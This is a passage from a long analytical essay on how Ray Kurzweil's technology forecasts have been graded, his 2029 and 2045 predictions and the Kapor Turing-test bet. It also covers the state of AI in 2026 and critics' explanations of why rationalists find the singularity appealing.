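The result is 7%, which matches Luu's score only by coincidence, because the parts of a real prediction are not independent and Luu graded a different list. Still, a forecaster with the same knowledge of the future can score 42% or 7%, depending on whether the grader counts the parts of each prediction separately or together.

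### Vague words, late arrivals and easy truths

Much of the disagreement is about how common something must be before a prediction of it counts as true. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil used "typical" for things that were merely unsurprising, and "common" for anything on sale, whatever its price and however few people owned it. A grader who uses these words in their ordinary sense will reject many predictions that Kurzweil accepts. Armstrong's assessors also disagreed with each other. In 2020 they were most divided over a statement that computing was everywhere, so that a student lacking a computer was "rarely an issue". They were next most divided over whether electronic memory had "fully replaced" rotating disks, which Armstrong thought was simply false because many computers still had hard disks.

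Graders can limit the argument by deciding in advance how to read ambiguous claims. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay about AI, interprets them as a careful reader would have in 2024, much like Armstrong's rule about a reader in 1999. This prevents a forecaster from choosing the most convenient meaning afterwards, though graders still have to imagine what someone else would have thought.

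Dates affect the scores less, because allowing a few extra years usually makes only a few more predictions correct. But extra time can also earn credit for the wrong reason. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. It did not, but a year later the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools and moved lessons online. Armstrong had told his assessors to ignore the pandemic. If he had allowed another two-year grace period, Kurzweil could have gained a point because of the pandemic, even though his prediction was about what progress in computing would make normal.

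Scores also rise if a forecaster predicts things that were almost certain to happen. Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalise such predictions because many things look obvious only in hindsight. His readers, for example, argued about whether China's rapid growth was obvious in 1999. One thought it was, since China was already the seventh-largest economy and had a huge population. Another pointed out that people had once been just as confident about Japan, whose economy then stagnated for years.

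One statement on the 2019 list, that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, was true well before Kurzweil wrote it. More assessors answered "cannot decide" to this than to any other statement, perhaps because they could not see what it was predicting. A scorer can reasonably leave out facts that were already well established in 1999, but it is harder to decide how to treat a prediction that only seems easy now.

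### Predictions that fail together

Many of the statements depend on one another. For example, nobody can use convincing virtual reality for medical examinations until someone builds it. All five of the unanimous failures come from one large mistake Kurzweil made about virtual reality. A grader who counted them as one prediction would give him a slightly better score.

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that linked statements could also inflate the score of a forecaster who grades himself. Suppose he makes two groups of four statements, and in each group three depend on the fourth. One group comes true and the other does not. He could count the first group as four successes but the second as a single failure, and score four out of five, or 80%. Counting every statement gives four out of eight, or 50%.

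This cannot explain much of Kurzweil's 86%, because he admitted to only three failures. If each had been counted as four, his score would have fallen to 81%. Linked statements have more effect on how precise the percentages are. A forecaster who is right about the price of chips will usually also be right about laptops and supercomputers, so 172 linked statements provide much less evidence of skill than 172 unrelated ones would.

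### Who does the grading

The graders themselves could explain the gap between 42% and 86%, even if every other explanation were ruled out. Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil assessed the same chapter, and both allowed predictions to come true a little late. Kurzweil judged generously, but the volunteers may also have made mistakes. One reader argued that people often mark correct predictions wrong because they don't know about the newest products, and that Kurzweil tends to think such products are more advanced and widespread than they are. Both errors seem to happen. The reader who regraded Armstrong's ten paragraphs almost marked one false before learning that the technology existed.

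Other forecasters grade themselves generously too. Luu describes a futurist who claimed five correct predictions out of ten. Most of the programmers who discussed this on the forum Hacker News credited the futurist with at most one.

Luu did not trust Armstrong's volunteers either, because many of them came from LessWrong, and he had seen its readers approve of plainly mistaken comments. He preferred the approach of Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy that reviewed its graders' answers and offered outsiders $5 for each correction. This is a good way to find factual errors, but it would do less to settle what "common" means, because people can agree on the facts about a product and still disagree about whether it is common.

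### The missing baseline

None of these scores shows whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster, because there is no record of how likely other experts thought each prediction was in 1999. Those probabilities would add up to the number of predictions the experts expected to come true. Suppose five of a forecaster's ten predictions come true, a score of 50%. That is a bad result if experts gave each prediction a 90% chance, because they expected nine successes, but a remarkable one if they gave each a 10% chance and expected only one.

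Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, and a specific prediction has more ways to be wrong than right. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong had written that even 30% would be much better than chance. But random guessing is a very low standard, since anyone who follows the news can beat it. One reader remembered reading the book at school as a teenager and marking which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Those notes would have been a better baseline than chance, though they recorded only one person's judgment.

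Another reader suggested comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future by psychic means and published a book of predictions in 1998. McMoneagle expected that by 2008 most cancers would have a cure and ordinary computers would have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too low. The comparison is reasonable because both men wrote at about the same time about some of the same subjects, so Kurzweil should score much higher if his method works.

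Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, compared Kurzweil with more conventional forecasters. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict the distant future. To test that claim, he had Arb Research collect and grade predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

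Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses. The table treats the judgements of Kurzweil in a similar way, leaving out "cannot decide" and combining the strong and weak verdicts:

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 30 or more | 44% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 47% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 10 | 48% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 20 | about 26% |

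On these figures Kurzweil did only slightly better over ten years than Asimov and Clarke did over thirty or more. The comparison is rough, because the graders were different and Kurzweil's figures are shares of judgements, while the others are shares of predictions. The predictions may also have differed in difficulty. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient idea with no trend behind it. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 48% right, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%. Armstrong's volunteers did not rate difficulty, so the same calculation isn't possible for Kurzweil.

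Karnofsky concluded that Kurzweil's record was between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes. He admitted he had no clear benchmark for "fine". Luu accused him of rounding up the numbers to support his views about AI, partly on the grounds that near misses are still wrong. If every ambiguous case and near miss counted as wrong, the three writers would score 35%, 40% and 28%. Luu also found that Arb had marked a passage as "unambiguously right" when it only asks questions about how computers might affect sport. The passage should not have counted, because it makes no prediction.

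Results from other studies vary widely. Karnofsky cites an assessment of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate, and two other studies with rates of 76% and 37%. Forecasts for a single year are not necessarily more accurate. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions about the following twelve months and counted 33 of them, or 48%, as correct. The score rises to 57% if partial successes earn half a point. Kurzweil's ten-year score does not look bad by comparison, although a report that publishes about ten predictions a year may deliberately choose uncertain ones.

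On Luu's stricter scale, Kurzweil's 7% falls between the 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku and the 10% of the business speaker Patrick Dixon. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% for predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so this score is not typical, but it shows that much higher scores are possible under the strict rules.

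The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He usually waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by one month. This is an excellent way to win bets, but hardly ever a way to predict a great change before most people can see it coming. A forecaster who tries to describe the world in 20 years will have a lower score but may still be more useful.

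### What 42% is evidence for

Armstrong and colleagues thought the 42% supported Kurzweil's model, in which computing continues to improve exponentially, and showed that he had some ability to work out the consequences. But his inflated self-assessment suggested to them that he did not learn much from his mistakes, so they advised readers to pay more attention to the model than to his opinions.

They limited this endorsement to computing. To test the broader law of accelerating returns, they imagined small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of complex life by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have stopped the Renaissance. If a general law sets the pace of evolution and technology, such accidents should make little difference, which contradicts most of what biologists and historians believe. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist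 who supported the law, and concluded that it was best seen as a literary device. Exponential growth in computing passed the same test, because it is hard to think of a small accident since the 1960s that would have stopped it while society remained technologically advanced.

The success rate is weak support even for the narrower model. A forecaster's predictions can come true for reasons unrelated to his theory. For example, the two 2019 predictions that the assessors rated highest, about the underclass and privacy, have little or nothing to do with exponential growth. Luu made the same point about the successes on the Wikipedia list. To test the model, a grader would have to check whether the predictions that follow from faster computers did better than the rest.

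### A decade early

Some people think Kurzweil is usually right about what will happen but about ten years too early, so that most of his predictions for 2009 were true by 2019. After Armstrong published the 2020 results, a reader asked whether anyone had established this, and someone replied with a link to a discussion on another forum. Nobody seems to have systematically regraded the 172 statements since.

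A second possibility is that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects. Both ideas imply that what he predicted in 1999 for 2009 would happen by 2019, so that year cannot distinguish between them. They differ about later forecasts:

| Kurzweil's date, set in 1999 | If he is ten years early | If everything takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

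The reader who suggested doubling the time gave that idea a 25% chance of being right and a fixed ten-year delay a 15% chance. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039, but he did not expect either pattern to hold. He thought some predictions would prove right, some premature and some wrong.

A higher score in 2029 would not by itself show that Kurzweil was merely early. As Armstrong pointed out, most of the predictions would stay true once they became true. Almost any forecaster of new inventions will therefore look better as the years pass, however poor the original dates were. Most of the late predictions would have to come true after about the same delay to support the ten-year theory.

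So far the delays have varied a great deal. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, but had done much better on software. Events since then have mostly fitted this. Luu, grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, rejected the one that computers would be making their own art and music in every field. Within a few years, anyone could use a program to produce pictures and songs on request. But chips are still made of silicon, not the carbon nanotubes Kurzweil expected, and no one sells a virtual body that feels real. If this pattern continues, his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which is mainly about software, should need a smaller correction to its date than his forecasts about bodies and materials.

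## The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has stated the 2029 forecast in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by that year. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, thought this clear enough to check without rewording. The stronger, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

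Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test as nearly the same as matching human abilities. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he argued that a machine would have to act less capable than it was to pass, because instant answers to hard sums would reveal that it was a machine. He concluded that by the time it passed, it would be far better than the best humans in most fields. This is a good reason to expect such a machine to be superhuman at some things. But a typed conversation doesn't test whether it can rewire a house or run a project for a month, so a machine could pass and still be unable to do much that people do.

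The 2045 forecast has no test. In 2005 Kurzweil tied the date to computing power, predicting that the machines produced in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. He already expected people to merge with machines, but in his 2024 book he defines the singularity as this merger. He predicts that people will connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. By that definition, if machines far surpass people by 2045 but nobody has merged with them, Kurzweil's singularity will not have happened, even though Good's intelligence explosion will have.

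### A slower curve and the same date

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil maintains that progress has "kept on schedule for the Singularity", but by his own figures it appears to have fallen behind. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. In 2005 he counted on a doubling every year or faster. Eighteen yearly doublings, from 2005 to 2023, would have multiplied the amount by about 262,000, which is 23 times the increase he reports.

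At the slower rate, the 2005 calculation no longer leads to 2045. A $1,000 computer had to go from the power of one brain in 2020 to that of ten billion brains, which takes about 33 doublings. At sixteen months each, that is 44 years, so the date becomes 2064. A millionfold increase over one brain's power takes only 20 doublings, or about 27 years, which leads to 2047. Kurzweil does not present this calculation, and the match with his unchanged date may be an accident. Still, the date has survived partly because he now expects much less computing power by then.

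Kurzweil is less attached to 2029 than to 2045. Asked about the Turing test on the radio programme Science Friday, he said a machine would probably pass before 2029, and mentioned that Elon Musk expected it within two years. But he kept 2045 as his date for the singularity. This is a little odd, because he believes that each advance speeds up the next, so reaching human-level AI early should bring the singularity forward too.

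### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would, arguing mainly that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

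Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules, which are much tougher than a casual chat:

1. Three judges each exchange typed messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
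3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

All the candidates are allowed to lie about themselves. The judges and the human candidates must not have had their intelligence enhanced by a machine, even through "the use of an external computer". By 2029 it may be hard to find anyone who strictly meets this requirement.

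If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass the ranking part of the test only about 56% of the time, because it has to finish roughly in the top half. The rules require at least three trials but do not specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass the ranking in all three, even a perfect imitation of a person would have only about an 18% chance. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, or their stand-ins, will have to settle such details.

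The bet was still open in 2026. Kurzweil can ask for a test before 2029 if he pays for it, but he has not been quick to claim victory. In 2014 the promoters of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, announced that it had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil had tried the program, found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. This was fair-minded of him, since he stood to gain from a lenient standard.

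Forecasters think he will probably win the bet. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question about it, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which stood at 85% in September 2025. The site's median date for an AI passing a separate test, which is also long and has expert judges trying to catch the machine out, was April 2029.

### The date beside other people's

Kurzweil writes that many observers in 1999 thought a machine would never pass the Turing test. Some did, and in 2008 Aaronson was still talking about millennia. But many others had given dates close to Kurzweil's. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky's first date was 2021.

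Armstrong and Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive, and they assigned a single year to each. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Kurzweil's date was fairly ordinary, at 30 years away when he first published it and 24 years away in 2005. The experts contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. They also tested the old joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

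When dozens of people spread their guesses over several decades, somebody is likely to be right by luck, so a correct date would be weak evidence that Kurzweil's method works. His consistency counts for more. Many forecasters keep AI about 20 years away however much time passes, but he has kept to 2029 since 1999, even as the date has come close enough that he could soon be proved wrong.

The consensus has since moved towards Kurzweil's date. According to his 2024 book, a survey of experts in 2018 pointed to about 2060. Metaculus users expected general AI in the 2040s or 2050s when he was writing early drafts, but by May 2022 they agreed with his date of 2029. At one point their forecast was as early as 2026, which he joked put him "in the slow-timelines camp". Such forecasts move in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, which follows a group of well-known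 forecasters, found that nearly all those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

A stricter definition of AGI still produces much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

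Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which both groups thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of reaching this milestone by 2039. Without that assumption, their figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so they thought 2029 very unlikely.

Kurzweil would reply that experts often underestimate the pace of progress. He cites Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, who said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe the contents of a picture would require another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. The next month, Google presented a program that could do it. One anecdote is weak evidence, and early AI forecasts were often too optimistic. But the 2026 panel may also have underestimated the pace. When the survey started, AI models could complete, with 80% reliability,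 software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The panel also forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, which is more directly relevant to the singularity. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would matter about as much as agriculture and 11% that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. Only the last is close to what Kurzweil expects, though his date is 2045.

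### Which kinds of "human-level" machines exist

Machines can already pass an easy Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, and the chats were much shorter than the two hours that Kapor and Kurzweil require. But the result shows that a machine can seem more human than real people do, which would help it in the wager's ranking test.

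Machines have gone furthest beyond ordinary human ability in mathematics. In late 2026, AI models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, open since 2002, and the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, a very large rise in 13 months, though the model still fails on most projects. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and a finished product, which many jobs lack.

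| Reading of "human-level" | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fools ordinary people in a short chat | Reached in 2025 |
| Passes the test in the Kapor bet | Not yet shown |
| Outdoes leading specialists on some problems | Reached in mathematics |
| Completes freelance projects as well as a professional | About two in five |
| Beats top professionals at all non-physical work | Not reached |
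| Does everything that any human can do | Not reached |

Some critics think performance is the wrong thing to measure. In 2026 an essay in *Nature* argued that AI already had human-level intelligence, partly because it had passed Turing tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that general intelligence means coping reliably with unfamiliar situations, and that companies can train their models to do well on any well-known test. They also argued that the same behaviour can have very different causes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs, even new ones, by whether they show people, but this does not mean the birds can reason. In one experiment, language models’ ratings of the reliability of news sources mostly matched people’s, but the models produced confident verdicts where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

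The pigeon example is a good warning against judging intelligence by one task. It is a much weaker objection to a machine that succeeds at thousands of different tasks, because that range is most of what people mean by general intelligence. Part of the critics' argument is also out of date. They dismissed AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated, sometimes obscure problems, found by recombining known techniques, but that description doesn't fit the Unique Games proof. Their point about reliability has held up better, and it may explain why a system that proves famous theorems fails on more than half of its freelance projects.

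### Can the date be right for the wrong reason?

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 relied on cheap hardware and then on copying the brain's methods. The hardware was years late by his own measure. Nobody has finished copying the brain, and developers built language models without doing so. If a machine passes the Kapor test in 2029, Kurzweil will have the right year even though both steps in his argument failed.

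In December 2026, Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms, meaning better methods of building and training models, had contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large computers. Another LessWrong user replied that the statement was about most of the models, so the largest could have used more. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at chip prices would have missed the main cause of the improvement.

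Kurzweil's defenders have a strong reply: good algorithms are of little use without fast computers. In 1964, while still at school, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the Perceptron. It had a single layer and could not recognise a letter in a new size or font. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers would solve this, but died in 1971 before he could try it. The idea was right, but computers took about half a century to become cheap enough to make full use of it. Kurzweil compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials. By his figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

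Newer methods depend on hardware too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta had used for Llama 3.1, and on weaker chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most important algorithmic innovations work best at large scale, so they would have been worth much less on the computers of 2005. Kaplan himself still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

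Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed also looks better than his account of how people would imitate the brain. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, their brain has performed about 10²⁵ calculations, and 10²⁶ is only ten times as many. Nobody knows whether a calculation in a brain is comparable to one on a chip, and the agreement could be a coincidence. But a guess in 2005 that a very capable AI would need about a human lifetime's worth of computing would have been roughly right.

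The defence supports the general claim that cheap computing makes machine intelligence possible and that somebody will then find a way to build it, but it gives much weaker support to a particular year. Companies made up for the slow fall in prices by spending far more than Kurzweil's $1,000, and they trained models on text instead of copying the brain. He had mentioned training on text in 2001 but had not used it to set the date. In the 2024 book he rightly praises neural networks for allowing people "to solve problems without understanding them", but this removes the reason he gave for waiting until 2029.

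### Nanobots and the merger with machines

Recent progress in AI has not brought people much closer to merging with machines. Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries, to link people's brains to the cloud without surgery. Brain implants in 2026 require an operation and record from a few thousand points at most, whereas the outer layer of the brain has about 16 billion neurons. Paralysed people have used implants to type and speak, but going from there to a link that multiplies a healthy person's intelligence would be a much larger step than any AI companies have taken since 2005.

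Training data is one reason for the difference. AI companies could train their models on the enormous supply of human writing on the internet, but no similar record exists of what billions of neurons do as a person thinks. Safety is another reason, because a company can release a flawed chatbot and correct it a week later, but nobody would accept that approach to a device in the brain. Only 16 years separate 2029 from 2045, and the gene-editing method behind the new sickle-cell therapy took eleven years to get from laboratory discovery to approved treatment, even though doctors edit the cells outside the body.

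Kurzweil answers that superhuman AI will do the engineering. This could save a lot of design time, and simulations might replace some experiments. Doctors would still have to put the devices into people and monitor the results for several years. The 2045 forecast will therefore be right only if the 2029 forecast is right and a slow kind of medicine becomes fast immediately afterwards.

His forecasts about ageing give reason for caution, since they also concern the body. He predicts that people's remaining life expectancy will eventually grow by more than one year each year, and he had already moved the date for this from 2011 to 2029. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reported his latest date and found scientists intrigued but "far from convinced".

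### Kinder reviews

Journalists have nevertheless become much friendlier to Kurzweil since chatbots became popular. In 2024 The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* said that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". The reviewer's complaints were mostly political. Kurzweil seemed untroubled by what governments and companies might do with such machines, defended the gig economy as a source of flexibility and leisure, and even regretted that Meta had stopped work on a device for translating brain waves into words. The review also swaps the dates of his chess prediction and its fulfilment. He predicted that a computer would win at chess in 1998, and it happened in 1997.

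Other reviewers separated Kurzweil's claims about computing from his other claims. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* found "sober historical analysis" in the 2024 book alongside "wild, futuristic leaps", and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia* said he ignored how unevenly progress happens. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more receptive in 2025, writing that the merger with machines "sounds wild, but look at his resume". BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* called Kurzweil the world's leading AI expert in its headline and confined its doubts to a few lines near the end.

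The magazine Popular Mechanics went further, publishing *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*, in which Orf (2025) wrote that the rise of AI was giving Kurzweil's predictions more credence. In November 2026 the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije reprinted an article by the same writer, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026). Its headline said 19 years instead of 20, but its comments from outside experts dated from July 2024.

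Orf also misreports the original forecast. According to the article, Kurzweil said in 1999 that AGI would arrive when technology could perform a trillion operations a second, which he expected in 2029. Kurzweil had expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2009, and he estimated that the human brain was 20,000 times faster. Orf ends by saying that there is currently no evidence against Kurzweil's timetable. That is nearly fair for 2029, since AI has advanced quickly and three years remain. But most of the article is about nanobots and the merger forecast for 2045, and the burden of proof for those is on Kurzweil.

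## Explanations of the singularity's appeal to rationalists

Rationalists and sceptics pride themselves on resisting comforting stories, yet some of them expect machines to transform or end human life within decades. Critics have attributed this to a desire for religion, misused cleverness, hero worship, a neglect of experiments, and money. The believers reply that they followed an argument from ordinary scientific premises.

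### Religion without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the religious explanation in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. On his account, Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world, expected a new one to replace it soon, and looked forward to living there in purified bodies. He found the same pattern in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which people escape their ageing bodies by becoming software. Someone who has stopped believing in God may still dread death and want history to have a purpose, and the singularity addresses both in engineering terms.

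Horgan (2025) made the charge more bluntly in *The Singularity Cult*, writing that believers "are too smart to worship God, so they worship tech". In 2008 he was the "token skeptic" at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people and told them that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it. He used to find this worship of technology funny, but he now thinks it is dangerous because of ChatGPT and the alliance between technology billionaires and President Trump.

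The political scientist Jon Lindsay finds the same pattern in talk about AGI. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) describes a prophecy in which the faithful upload their minds and live for ever while everyone else suffers a robot apocalypse. Some of the people involved use religious language themselves. Peter Thiel, who helped to start the Singularity Summit, has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist because Yudkowsky wants to restrain AI.

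The evidence for this explanation is mostly resemblance, which is easy to find. If Kurzweil's hopes count as heaven and Yudkowsky's fears count as hell, almost any dramatic forecast will fit. Nuclear missiles are real, yet a description of nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation.

The promise of comfort explains Kurzweil's views much better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it under anything like present conditions. He told Horgan in their Scientific American interview that it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times". Asked about immortality, he said that living much longer than a few trillion years would require cosmologists to be wrong about the fate of the universe. He does want to go on living, but wishful thinking does not easily explain why he predicts that he will probably be killed.

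### Becker's book and Ćirković's reply

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combined the religious explanation with an economic one in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to a review in Lawfare, he argues that Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky created a loosely shared vision in which people might use AI to turn whole galaxies into resources, or AI might use people as resources. Becker thinks this vision has led to false confidence that technology can cure all ills and give humanity an "immortal future in space".

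Horgan says Becker helped him see the singularity as a mutant form of capitalism, whose leaders want more life and territory as well as more money. In a talk at Horgan's university, Becker showed a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, arguing that people who never leave Earth will have to limit their numbers and energy use. In another clip, Altman said that climate change would not be particularly hard to deal with once there was a powerful superintelligence. These clips are good evidence of what attracts rich men to the singularity, but they explain much less about its appeal to readers of LessWrong.

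Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, answered Becker in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), an essay that also reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch. Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. He says Becker also contradicts himself by claiming that people will never leave Earth while warning that settling space will use up resources needed elsewhere.

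Neither pair of claims is a contradiction. People can waste a fortune on something impossible, as investors in perpetual-motion machines have done. A company that tries and fails to build a superintelligence can still pollute, put people out of work and sell weapons, which are among the harms that worry Horgan. Becker would contradict himself only if he wanted the regulation because he thought a superintelligence might arrive.

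Ćirković's argument about Mars is better. Becker wrote that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, people would be safer on Earth than in the Martian base Elon Musk wants to build. Everyone on Earth would probably die, he wrote, but everyone on Mars would definitely die without supply missions from Earth. Ćirković replied that a settlement would depend on Earth only at first, and that Becker was judging all future settlements by one early plan. He wrote that a Sumerian engineer who had seen only stone wheels might have concluded that a country without the right stone could never have carts. This is a fair objection to Becker's "never", but it does not show that a Martian colony could become self-sufficient.

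Becker and Ćirković also disagree about what technology is. Becker thinks that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. Ćirković answers that social solutions are technology too, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". Even if tax systems and treaties count as technology, that would not mean faster computers will help people agree on them.

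Ćirković makes the mistake he complains of when he discusses Becker's motives. Becker had dismissed some researchers as Silicon Valley's "kept futurists". Ćirković points out that Becker had a grant from a billionaire's foundation, and attributes Becker's book to socialist ideology. Neither man's funding or politics can show whether a superintelligence is possible, which Ćirković himself calls an empirical question. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky, calling the belief that advanced AI would exterminate people "unsupported nonsense" because new forms of life do not necessarily wipe out older ones. Bacteria, for example, flourished after complex cells evolved.

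### Experiments on control, stress and death

Part of the religious explanation can be tested. If faith in progress serves the same purpose as faith in God, people should rely on it more when they feel helpless or afraid. The Dutch psychologists Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt examined the effect of helplessness in *Yes we can* (2010), and Rutjens describes the experiments in detail in *Start making sense* (2012).

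In the first experiment, students recalled a recent event that they either could or could not control, then read a short essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had recalled a lack of control rated the essay's author more harshly. Perhaps they were just in a bad mood, so in the second experiment some participants read an equally critical essay about the Dutch railways instead. Imagining an uncontrollable future made people harsher towards the critic of progress but made almost no difference to their opinion of the critic of the railways. In the third, passengers on a flight felt less in control than students on a campus and believed more strongly in progress, but they were no more religious.

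Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific faith*, measured belief in science with statements such as "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge." They compared rowers about to race with rowers in training. In a second experiment, they asked people to write about either their own death or a toothache.

| Groups compared | What they rated | Less control or more stress | Comparison group |
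|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled an uncontrollable or controllable event (36 people) | Author of essay against progress, 1 to 9 | 4.42 | 5.63 |
| Imagined an uncontrollable or controllable future (half of 155) | Author of essay against progress, 1 to 9 | 4.06 | 5.01 |
| Imagined an uncontrollable or controllable future (other half) | Author of essay against railways, 1 to 9 | 4.61 | 4.71 |
| In an aeroplane (25) or on campus (18) | Belief in progress, 1 to 7 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
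| About to race (52) or training (48) | Belief in science, 1 to 6 | 4.03 | 3.54 |
| Wrote about death (31) or toothache (29) | Belief in science, 1 to 6 | 3.94 | 3.41 |

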